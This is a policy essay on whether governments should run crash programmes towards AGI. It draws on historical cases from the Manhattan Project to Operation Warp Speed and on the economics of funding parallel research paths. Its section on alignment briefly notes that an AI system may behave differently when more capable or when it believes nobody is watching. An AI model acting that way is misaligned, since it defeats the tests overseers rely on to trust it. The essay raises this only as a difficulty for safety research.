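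The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. The national plan of 2017 aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, and called for laws and ethical rules. The "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for building AGI. The strongest evidence that the government is pursuing AGI is an April 2023 statement in which the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase is the usual Chinese translation of AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task.

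These documents are useful but not decisive. The 2017 plan predates ChatGPT, and nearly everyone's expectations of AI have changed since then. If China's leaders decided to race for AGI, they probably did so recently and might not announce it. Soviet public statements were unreliable in the same way, since Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force and his successors hid their Moon programme by denying it existed.

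Critics who searched the US-China commission's 2024 report found nothing to support Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI. They found only general accounts of China's wish to lead in AI and to protect its industry from American restrictions. They also found elementary errors. The report refers to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as a model.

The errors suggest that no specialist checked the draft, but they are not evidence about China. The missing evidence matters more, because the commission had good reason to print any it found. The commission may have known more than it could publish, but a public case for a crash programme should not depend on readers assuming that secret evidence exists, particularly when the programme itself could provoke China into racing.

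### What would settle the question

A crash programme leaves traces because it has to concentrate people and equipment. Belfield suggests watching whether leading researchers stop publishing, where computing power is going and what governments are spending. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on fission, and he correctly warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb. When German papers on fission reappeared, Jones concluded that Germany was probably not building one.

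China did not look like a country running a secret race in late 2026, because its companies were still giving away some of their best models. A government that thought AGI would decide the balance of power would probably stop them. One company keeping one model to itself would mean little, because it might just want to charge for it. It would be much more worrying if several companies withdrew their models at the same time and their senior researchers stopped publishing.

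China's use of computing power would be better evidence. Satellite pictures cannot show what the chips in a data centre are doing, so analysts would need purchase records, human sources or inspections to learn whether the state had taken chips from competing companies and put them behind one project. They would also need to know what share of the likely sites they had checked, as the missile analysts eventually did. Finding no such project would be strong evidence against one if they had checked nearly all of China's large data centres, but not if they had checked only a tenth.

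Congress could now ask American intelligence agencies for a joint estimate of Chinese work on AGI, with a public summary that includes any disagreements between them. RAND's analysts went wrong partly because they saw only one agency's numbers. Congress could also ask each agency what evidence would change its assessment, and require a new estimate every six months while any American crash programme lasted.

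## Can a crash programme succeed before the science is settled?

Even when a rival really is racing, a crash programme helps only if extra money speeds up the work. Extra money seems to have sped up the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, but not the computing programmes of the 1980s. A common explanation is that a crash programme's success depends on people knowing the remaining steps to the goal.

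Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use "surface area" to mean the number of people who can usefully work on a problem at once. The area is small when progress depends on a chain of insights, because a thousand extra physicists are little help if everyone is waiting for one idea. It grows once researchers have split the problem into parts that separate teams can solve. Levin and Maas think the United States could have spent 40 percent of its national income on military nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935. Nobody had discovered fission yet, so researchers would not have known what to build.

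This explanation is too easy to apply in hindsight. Anyone can say that a programme had a runway because it succeeded, or lacked one because it failed. A government needs a test that relies only on what people know at the start.

### What nobody knew in 1942 and 1961

Martin and Halina argue in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that physicists had done the hard scientific work before the project began. The remaining work was mostly engineering, such as producing enough bomb material and getting it to explode.

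The Manhattan Project was a risky undertaking because it began before the science was settled. When President Roosevelt tentatively approved a bomb in January 1942, nobody had yet produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Physicists in Chicago managed it that December, the month in which he gave final approval. According to the Congressional Research Service, planners first expected to spend about $148 million by 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. That roughly fifteenfold difference suggests that they had little idea what the work would involve at full scale. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos also found that their first design for a plutonium bomb, which fired one piece of plutonium at another, would not work because the material would start to react too early. They had to switch to a harder design that used explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides.

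Apollo also began with large gaps in knowledge. Its eventual plan required two spacecraft to dock in orbit around the Moon, and nobody docked two spacecraft anywhere until 1966. In 1961 nobody knew whether astronauts would stay healthy on a trip of a week or more, or whether the Moon's surface would support a lander. The engines for the Moon rocket tended to burn unstably, and engineers took years to fix the problem, largely by trial and error.

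A crash programme can succeed even when many problems are unsolved at the start. The planners of the Manhattan Project and Apollo had a fairly good list of those problems and at least one plausible way to attack most of them. A small group at Los Alamos was already working on implosion when the first plutonium bomb design failed, and NASA could test docking with two smaller spacecraft. Tests could also give the planners clear answers quickly, such as whether a bomb exploded.

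### Energy research and the problem of buyers

The Congressional Research Service compares both programmes with American energy research after 1973 on funding, the perceived threat, the clarity of the goal and who the customer was. It doesn't compare the state of the science, which the last row of this table adds.

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Energy research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in budget years | 5 | 14 | 35 |
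| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion | $118 billion |
| Goal | An atomic bomb | People on the Moon and safely back | Diverse, affordable and clean energy |
| Customer | The government | The government | Mostly private buyers |
| Science at the start | Fission known, large-scale production untried | Rocketry known, docking and landing untried | Different for each technology |

Energy research disappointed people, but not for lack of money. It cost about as much as the other two programmes put together, though over a much longer time. At its peak, between 1975 and 1980, it received about $7 billion a year, the same as Apollo's average.

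A crash programme can also fail when the science is settled, because nobody wants to buy what it produces. In 1980 Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support large plants that industry thought too risky. Chemists had known for decades how to make liquid fuel from coal, and Germany had done so on a large scale during the Second World War. But oil became cheaper, people objected to the plants on environmental grounds, the Reagan administration gave the corporation little support, and it closed in 1986.

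Mowery, Nelson and Martin (2010), in *Technology policy and global warming*, explain that this problem did not affect the bomb or the Moon landing because the government developed both technologies for its own use. Clean energy has to replace working equipment in power stations, cars and farms that belong to millions of different owners. The first versions of a new technology usually cost more and break down more often than the old one. Much of the improvement comes from using it, so somebody has to buy it before it can compete. Mowery and colleagues point out that a central office cannot simply order this to happen. They prefer American agricultural research as a model. Federal and state governments share its cost, local research stations adapt the work to their own soils and crops, and studies have found high returns.

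Their argument applies to AI if the aim is widespread use, as it is in Chessen and Martell's Apollo-style plan. It applies much less to a government that wants a single powerful system for its own use. Such a government would be its own customer, as the US Air Force was when it tried to build a nuclear-powered aircraft.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

The Air Force began work on a nuclear-powered bomber in 1946, hoping for an aircraft that would not have to land for fuel. An ordinary jet engine burns fuel to heat air, which then rushes out of the back. In General Electric's design, the air would instead pick up heat as it passed through a nuclear reactor. A rival design by Pratt & Whitney used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine.

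Physicists understood reactors, but nobody had built one light enough to fly and hot enough to drive a jet, with a shield that would protect the crew. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactor, later said that the programme had needed many breakthroughs in materials, shielding and controls. *Giving Wings To The Atom*, a chronology of the work, reports that an expert study in 1948 estimated that success would take 15 to 20 years and $2 billion. In 1952 the Air Force chose 1956 as the date for the nuclear-powered aircraft's first flight. The defence secretary abruptly cancelled the test bomber in 1953, according to Air Force Materiel Command.

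The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the programme had eight different aims between 1952 and 1961. Some were for an early flight, others were only for research, and one lasted about two months. An $8 million building for testing the engine and aircraft was hardly used except for storage. In 1959 the Pentagon's research director complained that most of the money had gone on "attempts to find short cuts to early flight" and very little on a better reactor. For example, engineers had tested how well tyres and oils resisted radiation, although they had no engine that could power the aircraft. He thought they were still at least four years from one that could "just barely fly".

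The government cancelled the nuclear aircraft programme in March 1961, after spending $1.04 billion without building a prototype. The missing science was only one reason. The GAO put more weight on the programme's changing aims, and the need for the aircraft had shrunk as missiles and ordinary bombers improved. The programme had also spent only about half of what the 1948 study expected. A steadier effort might eventually have produced an aircraft, but the early flight date encouraged managers to buy things an aircraft would need and neglect the reactor, which they didn't know how to build.

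### The Fifth Generation project

By the late 1970s Japanese computer companies had largely caught up with their foreign rivals, and Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry wanted the country to contribute something original. A committee met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to decide what that should be. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces an account of the resulting Fifth Generation project by Koichi Furukawa, one of its researchers. Engineers had distinguished earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips. The fifth would be distinguished by its ability to reason from stored knowledge.

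The committee bet on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. If the programmer enters the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, the computer can conclude that Anna is Carla's grandmother. Each such step is called an inference. The committee also bet on parallel machines, which divide a job among many processors. It planned a prototype with about 1,000 processors that could make between 100 million and 1 billion inferences a second.

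The ministry spent about 8 billion yen on basic methods in the first three years of the Fifth Generation project, 22 billion on parts of the system in the next four, and 25 billion on the complete prototype in the last four. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives a total of about 54 billion yen ($417 million) and a staff of about 100 young engineers, who worked for a new institute called ICOT.

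The researchers soon found that logic programming and parallel computing did not fit together well. Prolog, the logic language they had chosen, had no built-in way to do several things at once, so they designed a language that did, called KL1, and built machines to run it. The IPSJ Computer Museum lists five models of parallel machine, the largest with 512 processors. The researchers also wrote an operating system and programs for proving theorems, analysing genes and reasoning about legal cases. They fell short of the planned number of processors and needed an extra year, but they built much of what they had promised.

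Rick Stevens, an American computer scientist who had worked with ICOT, concluded in *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project* (1992) that the researchers had shown that a whole computer system could run on logic. But their special hardware was no faster for this work than general-purpose hardware, and the system was not easy enough to use to persuade people to switch.

Building special machines was risky because companies sold ordinary processors in enormous numbers and could afford to keep redesigning them. According to Furukawa, the number of circuits on a chip was quadrupling every three years. Suppose the speed of ordinary processors also quadrupled every three years. A special processor designed to be four times as fast as current ones would have no advantage when it went on sale if it took three years to build. Outsiders also couldn't run most of ICOT's large programs properly without one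 of its machines. In 1993 the ministry began a two-year follow-on project to move the software to ordinary computers.

Faster inference would not have been enough, because people still had to write the rules, and no one knew how to write down everything a person knows about the world. Neural networks later offered a way around this problem by learning from examples.

Whether the FGCS project failed depends on what it was for. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, calls it an outstanding success as science, though he had shared its leader's faith in logic since 1979. He also accepts that its economic effect so far was probably close to zero. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, present the defence that the project was basic research for the whole world and never aimed to help Japanese industry compete. Stevens thinks much of the criticism came from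 people who confused basic research, where a negative result is useful, with product development. But the planners caused some of that confusion by specifying a machine ten years in advance, which is unusual in basic research. They had nearly enough settled science to build a parallel logic machine, but no such basis for a computer that could reason about the world as people do.

Other countries responded before Japan had built the machine. Stevens thinks Americans and Europeans feared losing both their lead in basic research and an important new market. He traces several efforts to that fear, including Britain's Alvey programme, the European industrial research centre ECRC, the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, and MCC, a research consortium of American companies. According to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), American computer scientists were also worried but saw a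 chance to get more money from Congress.

### Strategic Computing

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent $1 billion on the Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, on top of its usual computing budget. It commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the initiative but later withdrew its support. Shiman then left, and Roland finished the book.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office and had helped to create the internet, drew the plan as a pyramid. The bottom layer was support for researchers, including a service that made chips from designs sent in by universities. The next layers were better chips, then parallel computers, and then AI software to run on them. The top layer was machine intelligence. DARPA wanted computers that could see, hear, speak and think, and carry out ten billion instructions a second. It meant to develop every layer together, so that each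 would be ready when the one above needed it. Research agencies usually fund one problem at a time, or support a whole field and hope for useful results.

Kahn did not believe anyone could schedule research, and wanted to follow whatever looked promising. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, thought Congress would pay only for something it could picture. He insisted on three military applications with target dates: a self-driving vehicle, a computer assistant for fighter pilots (the Pilot's Associate), and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The published plan contained both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, although they rested on incompatible ideas about research. By the end of 1985, Kahn, Cooper and Lynn Conway, whom DARPA had hired to carry out the plan, had all left. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme on the programme, none of which lasted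 long.

The vehicle showed the problem most clearly. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, had to demonstrate it in public on fixed dates, and in May 1985 it followed about a kilometre of road at roughly three kilometres an hour. These deadlines gave the company good reason to use whatever worked on its test road instead of waiting for universities to develop a general computer vision method. Roland and Shiman call one part of their account "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". Researchers never found a method that could reliably turn millions of data points from the vehicle's sensors into a coherent picture of the scene. DARPA cancelled the vehicle, although Carnegie Mellon University kept developing its own.

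Expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, had a similar problem. Programmers could write one for a particular job, but the plan needed a general version that they could adapt to many jobs. Nobody managed to combine the necessary methods of reasoning in one program.

The hardware did far better than the planners had expected. In 1991 a parallel computer that Intel built for DARPA set a speed record of 8.6 billion calculations a second. But most AI problems of the time were solved step by step, which made them hard to divide among processors. Stephen Squires, who managed this part of the programme and later the whole computing office, came to treat speed as the goal. He wanted a machine that could perform a trillion operations a second, and assumed that people would find uses for it.

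Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 made it harder to keep the programme's layers connected, and a new head of the computing office cut AI funding. DARPA gradually shifted to "high performance computing" for scientific problems such as weather forecasting. Strategic Computing officially ended on 30 June 1993. Roland and Shiman write that "only the accountants noticed", and argue that Congress should require a review of any programme this large.

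### The case that the money was well spent

The programme did produce useful results. By the late 1980s the Navy was using two of the programme's planning systems extensively. By 1989 a speech program could recognise a thousand-word vocabulary from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, in close to real time. In 1990 the military used another program to plan the move of an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. People have said that this program alone repaid everything DARPA spent on AI during the initiative, though Roland and Shiman report the claim without a calculation. The programme also helped convince sceptics that parallel computers could work, even though Thinking Machines, which made the best known of them, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

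Roland and Shiman conclude that Strategic Computing "failed for want of connection", but that it probably spent its money as effectively as any government research programme. Both judgements can be right. It failed as a crash programme because the layers of its pyramid never came together to produce machine intelligence. It still did well as a source of research grants, and most of its lasting results did not depend on the rest of the pyramid.

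The historians' explanation is close to the runway test. Apollo's managers had to connect parts that already existed or were within reach, while DARPA's had to connect parts that nobody had invented yet and couldn't plan how these would fit together. Kahn believed in 1983 that chips, computers and AI were all ready for rapid progress. He was right about chips and computers, which shows how easily real progress in part of a field can make the whole field look ready.

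### Does AI have a runway now?

Levin and Maas suggest six signs that AGI has a runway:

- Researchers have a list of smaller problems whose solutions would add up to AGI.
- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of computing, data or time will bring.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on new ideas.
- Several approaches are available if one fails.
- Experiments give results quickly.
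- Companies and governments behave as if they know how to use much more money.

In 2020 Levin and Maas thought the runway was probably still some way off. Their main evidence was that no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars, although five technology firms each had research budgets above $10 billion a year. Training GPT-3, the most striking language model of the time, had cost an estimated $12 million.

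By late 2026 this sign had reversed, because companies were spending far more on AI than any state. Their spending is strong evidence that people with inside knowledge think money can buy progress. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a company can profit from AI that falls well short of it. Insiders can also be wrong together, as Kahn and many of his colleagues were about AI software in 1983.

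Some of the other signs that a crash programme could succeed have also strengthened. Developers can predict fairly well how much a language model's errors will fall when they train it with more computing power and data. When DARPA funded computer vision, nobody could predict what twice the money would achieve. The small gap between Chinese and American companies suggests that progress does not depend on one team's secret insight, though copying may explain part of it. Hiring twice as many scientists does not reliably produce twice as many ideas, but this becomes less of a limit as AI systems take over research work, because money spent on chips then buys research labour too.

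The goal is much less clear for AGI than it was for the Manhattan Project. Everyone at the project's first test knew that it had worked, but Martin and Halina pointed out in 2019 that researchers did not agree on how they would recognise AGI. A computer can check a program or a mathematical proof quickly, but it may take years to learn whether an AI system gave good advice about running a company. Researchers can see an error rate falling without knowing how low it must go before a system can do such work as well as a person.

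The evidence therefore supports a runway towards much more capable AI, and a long one in fields where computers can check the answers. It doesn't show that the same runway leads to AGI, which would have to match people in nearly everything. A government could still decide that the chance that it does is high enough to act on. Levin and Maas note that the possibility deserves attention even if nine attempts are premature and only the tenth succeeds. They also warn that a state that believes it has found a runway will expect its rival to find one too, so it may start its own programme early.

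Even settled science would not by itself justify a national programme. Levin and Maas imagined a state spending ten to a hundred times as much as existing projects, which they thought only the richest governments could afford. Such a multiple was realistic when laboratories spent millions or a few billion, but ten times the budget of a laboratory that already spends $50 billion a year would be $500 billion. A state could once have gained an advantage by being the only one willing to pay, but companies' own spending has removed much of it.

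### Why alignment is different

A runway for capability doesn't imply one for alignment research. The six signs apply to both, but most of them are weaker for alignment.

The first difficulty is knowing when safety research is finished. Developers can test whether an AI system can solve a hard problem by giving it one, but good behaviour in a test doesn't prove that a system is reliable, because it may behave differently once it is more capable or believes that nobody is watching. Some failures may appear only in systems that don't exist yet, so researchers cannot get quick feedback on them. They also have no agreed list of problems that, once solved, would make a superintelligence safe, and no formula for how much safer each extra dollar would make a system.

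Even before the science is settled, money can help by paying for tests, computing power to run experiments, and many teams to try different ideas at once. Alignment has several rival approaches, so it makes sense to pursue them in parallel. The Manhattan Project's managers also paid for rival ways of making bomb material, but they could measure how much each produced. Alignment researchers have no equally clear measure for choosing between methods.

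In September 2026, some AI company heads supported a slowdown, which is some evidence that safety work was progressing more slowly than AI development. They might have had other motives, such as protecting their lead, but supporting a slowdown would be odd if they thought more money could help safety work catch up just as well.

A crash programme could cause alignment research to fall behind AGI development even if it funded both generously. Suppose that, at the present pace, building AGI and learning how to make it safe would each take eight years. If extra money cut the first to four years but the second only to six, AGI would arrive two years before anyone knew how to make it safe.

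When the Strategic Computing programme's computers improved faster than its AI software, its managers pursued computing speed, which they could measure, and gave up the original goal. Managers of an AI programme with a deadline might be similarly tempted to count rising test scores as success and put off work on alignment. Levin and Maas treat it as a warning sign when leading scientists cannot say how they would use a vastly larger budget. Before starting a crash programme, a government could ask the people building more capable systems and the people trying to align them, separately, how they would use such a budget.

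## What haste costs in money and in other research

Even a programme with a clear path to its goal can cost more than its result is worth. Its total spending is the easiest figure to find, but that includes money a slower programme would also have spent. The cost of haste is the extra money a government spends to finish sooner. Haste also displaces research that other people would have done with the same staff and equipment.

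### What the programmes cost

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | All US nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 | 1940–1996 |
| Total | $22 billion (2008 dollars) | $98 billion (2008 dollars) | $5.5 trillion (1996 dollars) |
| Average per year | $4 billion | $7 billion | $98 billion |
| Share of federal spending | 1% in the peak year | 2.2% in the peak year | Almost 11% over the whole period |

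The figures for the first two programmes come from the Congressional Research Service, which also finds that each cost about 0.4 percent of American GDP in its peak year. The same share of America's 2025 GDP, roughly $30 trillion, would be about $120 billion a year.

The Manhattan Project's share of federal spending looks small because the government was also paying for a world war. According to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, the United States spent about three times as much on tanks as on the project. Brookings also divides the project's cost by the four bombs built by August 1945, which gives $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. That average is misleading because the plants could go on making material for more bombs. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, finds that nearly three quarters of the money was spent on building the plants and the rest on running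 them.

Apollo's total cost depends on which spending is counted. The table uses a NASA figure of $19.4 billion, not adjusted for inflation, but NASA has also published a figure of $25.4 billion without explaining the difference.

The arms race cost far more than either. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) summarises *Atomic Audit*, a four-year study of American spending on nuclear weapons that Schwartz edited. In an average year the United States spent more than four times what the whole Manhattan Project had cost. Only 7 percent of the total went on bombs and warheads, while more than half went on the aircraft, missiles and submarines that carried them. Cleaning up the factories and dismantling old weapons would bring the total to $5.8 trillion.

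All these figures are rough because many units of the Army, Navy and Air Force had both nuclear and conventional duties, and the government never recorded how much it spent on each. Schwartz counted 15 percent of the cost of these forces as nuclear, which he considers a cautious estimate. Counting 20 percent would add $400 billion.

The total rose partly because the Atomic Energy Commission paid nearly all the cost of making warheads, so the armed services could order more without giving up anything in their own budgets. In 1957 the head of the Navy thought 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, but the United States already had about six times that many.

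Schwartz's total doesn't separate the cost of haste from what the United States would have spent on nuclear weapons anyway. The clearest example of hasty spending came after the Korean War began, when the government rushed to expand its production of bomb materials. In 1953 alone, it committed almost as much money to this expansion as the whole Manhattan Project had cost. Officials knew that the new plants would take years to produce anything and could not help in Korea. By 1964 the country had so much enriched uranium that it stopped making more for weapons.

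### Why a shorter schedule costs more

The time-cost trade-off is the extra money needed to finish the same project sooner. The economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer applied the idea to weapons programmes in a 1962 book. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) recalls that they first heard it suggested at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and describes three ways a manager can spend more to finish sooner.

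One way to speed up a project is to add people. The best engineers for a job are usually working on it already, so each new group tends to contribute less than the last. Hurried hiring also takes time from experienced staff, who have to train the newcomers.

Another way to save time is to overlap stages that would normally follow each other. Suppose a factory takes two years and $100 million to build, and a one-year test will show whether its design works. Waiting for the test means finishing in three years. A manager who starts building at once could finish in two, but might have to discard a year's work. If the design has a 30 percent chance of failing and the manager spends half the money in the first year, the manager loses $15 million on average in return for a 70 percent chance of saving a year.

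The Manhattan Project took a gamble with K-25, a plant that separated uranium isotopes by pushing gas through a very fine metal barrier. Construction began before anyone had made a good enough barrier. In January 1944 Groves switched to a new type, and workers had to strip and refit an Illinois factory meant to make the old one.

The third way is to pay for several solutions at once, knowing that some of the work will turn out to be unnecessary.

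Some people who ran large programmes did not believe that finishing sooner cost more. General Bernard Schriever, who led the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, told economists in the early 1960s that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He had a point, because offices and permanent staff cost money every month that a project continues. Peck and Scherer allowed for this by assuming that costs also rise if a project goes too slowly. A government that replaces a badly run slow programme with a well-run faster one may save both time and money, but once the obvious delays are gone, further speed costs more.

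The financial cost of haste is hard to measure because nobody develops the same weapon twice at different speeds. Peck and Scherer compared twelve weapons programmes with their original forecasts. On average, development cost 3.2 times as much as forecast but took only 1.36 times as long, so managers seem to have protected the schedule more than the budget. But haste did not cause all of the extra cost, because contractors often made low forecasts to win the work and a slower programme would also have met some of the same problems. The same is true of the Manhattan Project, which cost about fifteen times its first estimate.

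Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues came closer to measuring the trade-off between time and cost in *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971). They used managers' estimates for 29 new products to study why cost was more sensitive to the schedule for some products than for others. They also compared the time each project took with the time that would have been most profitable. This is better evidence than a comparison with early forecasts, but the managers were guessing about schedules that never happened. Commercial products are also a weak guide to a project as unusual as the first atomic bomb.

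### Paying for several routes at once

The cost of parallel paths is easier to calculate because it follows from a few assumptions about probability. Suppose a government has three independent paths to the same goal. Each costs $1 billion, takes a year and has a 40% chance of success.

If the government runs all three routes together, it pays 3 and has its answer in one year. If it runs them in turn and stops when one works, it always pays for the first. It pays for the second only if the first fails (probability 0.6), and for the third only if the first two both fail (probability 0.36). The average cost is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96. Each route takes a year, so the average time is 1.96 years. Either way, all three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so the chance of success is 0.784.

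Running all three routes at once therefore adds, on average, 1.04 times the cost of one route. Running them in turn delays success by one year with a probability of 0.24 and by two years with a probability of 0.144, an average loss of 0.528 years of use. Dividing 1.04 by 0.528 gives about 2, so the government should run all three at once if a year's use of the result is worth more than about twice the cost of one route.

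Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, calculated, without data from real projects, what should happen when many approaches each have a small chance of success. The next table applies his formulas to 60 approaches that each cost $1,000, take a year and have a 5 percent chance of working. Together they have about a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success. The table assumes that researchers divide the approaches into equal rounds and stop after the first round that produces a success.

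| Planned rounds | Approaches in each round | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | $23,800 | 2.4 years |
| 4 | 15 | $26,700 | 1.8 years |
| 3 | 20 | $29,700 | 1.5 years |
| 2 | 30 | $36,400 | 1.2 years |
| 1 | 60 | $60,000 | 1 year |

Each step towards a faster schedule costs more than the one before. Going from six rounds to three adds about $6,000 and saves nearly eleven months on average, while going from two rounds to one adds almost $24,000 and saves less than three months. In a similar calculation in 2011, Scherer found that two rounds were much more profitable than one, but that a third or fourth made little difference. A government in a hurry could often get most of the speed it wants by starting half the possible projects now and keeping the rest in reserve.

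Haste also costs more when the funder needs to be nearly certain of success. In Scherer's model, a funder who wants a 50 percent chance of success pays 1.4 times as much to try everything at once as to spread the work over 25 rounds. A funder who wants a 99 percent chance pays 4.3 times as much. Being that sure requires planning many more approaches, and a funder who spreads them out would rarely need to try them all.

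The model leaves out learning between rounds, which usually favours patience. Researchers can use an early failure to choose a better second attempt only if they work one after another. Teams working at the same time may still help each other, though Scherer expected this to matter less.

The routes also have to be independent. Suppose the three routes in the first example all depend on one assumption, which has a 20 percent chance of being wrong, and each has a 50 percent chance of success if the assumption is right. Every route still has a 40 percent chance of success, but the chance that at least one works falls from 78 percent to 70 percent. Scherer thought this was a particular danger inside one organisation, where parallel teams tend to follow the ideas its leaders favour. A single national programme could therefore pay for many teams whose approaches differ little.

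Developing several designs in parallel can, under some conditions, save money as well as time. Nelson, the economist who explained why companies underfund basic research, showed this in 1961 with a hypothetical fighter aircraft. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 percent chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. Otherwise the design is poor and needs $100 million and 50 months.

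With one prototype, the aircraft costs $90 million and takes 58 months on average. With two, it costs $88 million and takes 51 months, because the Air Force is less likely to be left with a poor design. A third cuts the time to about 46 months but raises the cost to $91 million. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the Air Force $1 million, which made three prototypes the best choice.

Nelson considered only prototypes built at the same time. Scherer added the option of building up to three, one after another, and stopping at the first good design. This costs only $80 million on average but takes 66 months. Building them this way would be the better choice if a month's delay cost the Air Force less than about half a million dollars.

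*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended developing several designs in parallel most strongly when the Air Force wanted a large advance, did not know which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system. The last condition is the hardest to meet in a crash programme. The Manhattan Project built a trial reactor before it made plutonium at Hanford, but it built full-size plants for its two main methods of enriching uranium without building trial plants first.

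### The rival routes to a bomb

In May 1942 the project's scientists were considering five ways to make bomb material, and expected each to cost about $100 million. Three separated the rare form of uranium, and two made plutonium in different kinds of reactor. The managers later added a fourth uranium method, thermal diffusion. The table shows Brookings' figures for what each method had cost by the end of 1945, in dollars of the time.

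| Route | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25) | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12) | $478 million | Finished the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Plutonium from graphite reactors (Hanford) | $390 million | Plutonium for the test bomb and the Nagasaki bomb |
| Heavy water for another type of reactor | $27 million | A back-up that Hanford did not need |
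| Thermal diffusion (S-50) | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |
| Centrifuge | No production plant | Dropped in November 1942 |

The three main routes each cost roughly four to five times what the scientists had expected. The two big uranium plants used more than half of the project's money and supplied the uranium for one of the three bombs that the United States exploded in 1945. With hindsight, the government could have built only Hanford and had a bomb by the same summer for much less money.

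Nobody could have known in 1942 which method of making material for the atomic bomb would work best. Scherer notes that the methods' ranking by promise changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge seemed most promising. A manager who had backed only the centrifuge would have had nothing to show a year later, although other countries eventually made it work. Backing only plutonium would also have been risky, since the first plutonium bomb design failed in 1944.

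The Hiroshima bomb needed the output of several uranium plants, because none could make enough highly enriched uranium alone in time. Some of the apparently duplicated effort was therefore part of a single production line, though managers had not planned this.

The Manhattan Project cost little compared with the war. Brookings puts American spending on the Second World War at about $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, or more than $70 billion a month. At that rate, the project cost about as much as nine days of fighting. If the bomb shortened the war by two weeks, it saved more money than it cost, though historians still disagree about how far it hastened Japan's surrender. This calculation also leaves out the people the bombs killed and the later cost of the arms race.

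### Operation Warp Speed

The American search for a COVID-19 vaccine is a more recent case with clearer benefits. In May 2020 the government launched Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses by January 2021. The fastest vaccine developed before then, for mumps, had taken about four years.

Moncef Slaoui and Matthew Hepburn, two of the programme's leaders, wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2020 that they wanted several vaccine technologies, with two candidates for each. This dealt with the problem of independence, because a flaw in one technology would probably not affect the others. The programme's main portfolio contained six vaccines based on three technologies.

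Under the programme, companies also built up manufacturing while large trials were still running, and the government agreed to bear much of the loss if a vaccine failed. The trials still involved tens of thousands of people, and the regulator had their results to examine before it allowed anyone to sell a vaccine. Most of the extra risk was therefore to public money.

American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in December 2020, Johnson & Johnson's in February 2021 and Novavax's in 2022. They never authorised AstraZeneca's, and the Sanofi–GSK vaccine came too late to matter much. Operation Warp Speed had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, far short of its target, but it had produced two very effective vaccines within eight months of its launch.

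The government committed well over $10 billion, some of it to vaccines that Americans hardly used, but getting a vaccine even a few weeks earlier could have justified the whole programme. The American economy produced about $21 trillion a year, so if the pandemic was reducing output by only 2 percent, it was costing $35 billion a month. In January 2021 COVID-19 was also killing about 3,000 Americans a day.

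Some of the speed came from outside Warp Speed. Pfizer paid for its own development, and the US government agreed to pay nearly $2 billion for 100 million doses only if the vaccine succeeded. BioNTech, Pfizer's German partner, had money from the German government. Scientists had also learned from earlier coronaviruses which protein a vaccine should target. The programme built partly on years of public research, so the same money could not have produced the same vaccines in 1990.

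The bomb and the vaccines were good candidates for parallel paths because each month of delay mattered a great deal and tests could show clearly which routes worked. The nuclear-powered aircraft also had two rival engine designs, but missiles were making the aircraft less useful every year, so paying extra to get it sooner made little sense.

### When money arrives faster than researchers

A priority programme can take money, staff or equipment that other projects would have used, and its budget does not show this displacement. Managers can sometimes find a substitute, as the Manhattan Project did for copper but could not do for trained physicists. The magnets at Y-12 needed thousands of tons of copper, which was scarce because the Army needed it for ammunition, so the project borrowed silver from the US Treasury instead.

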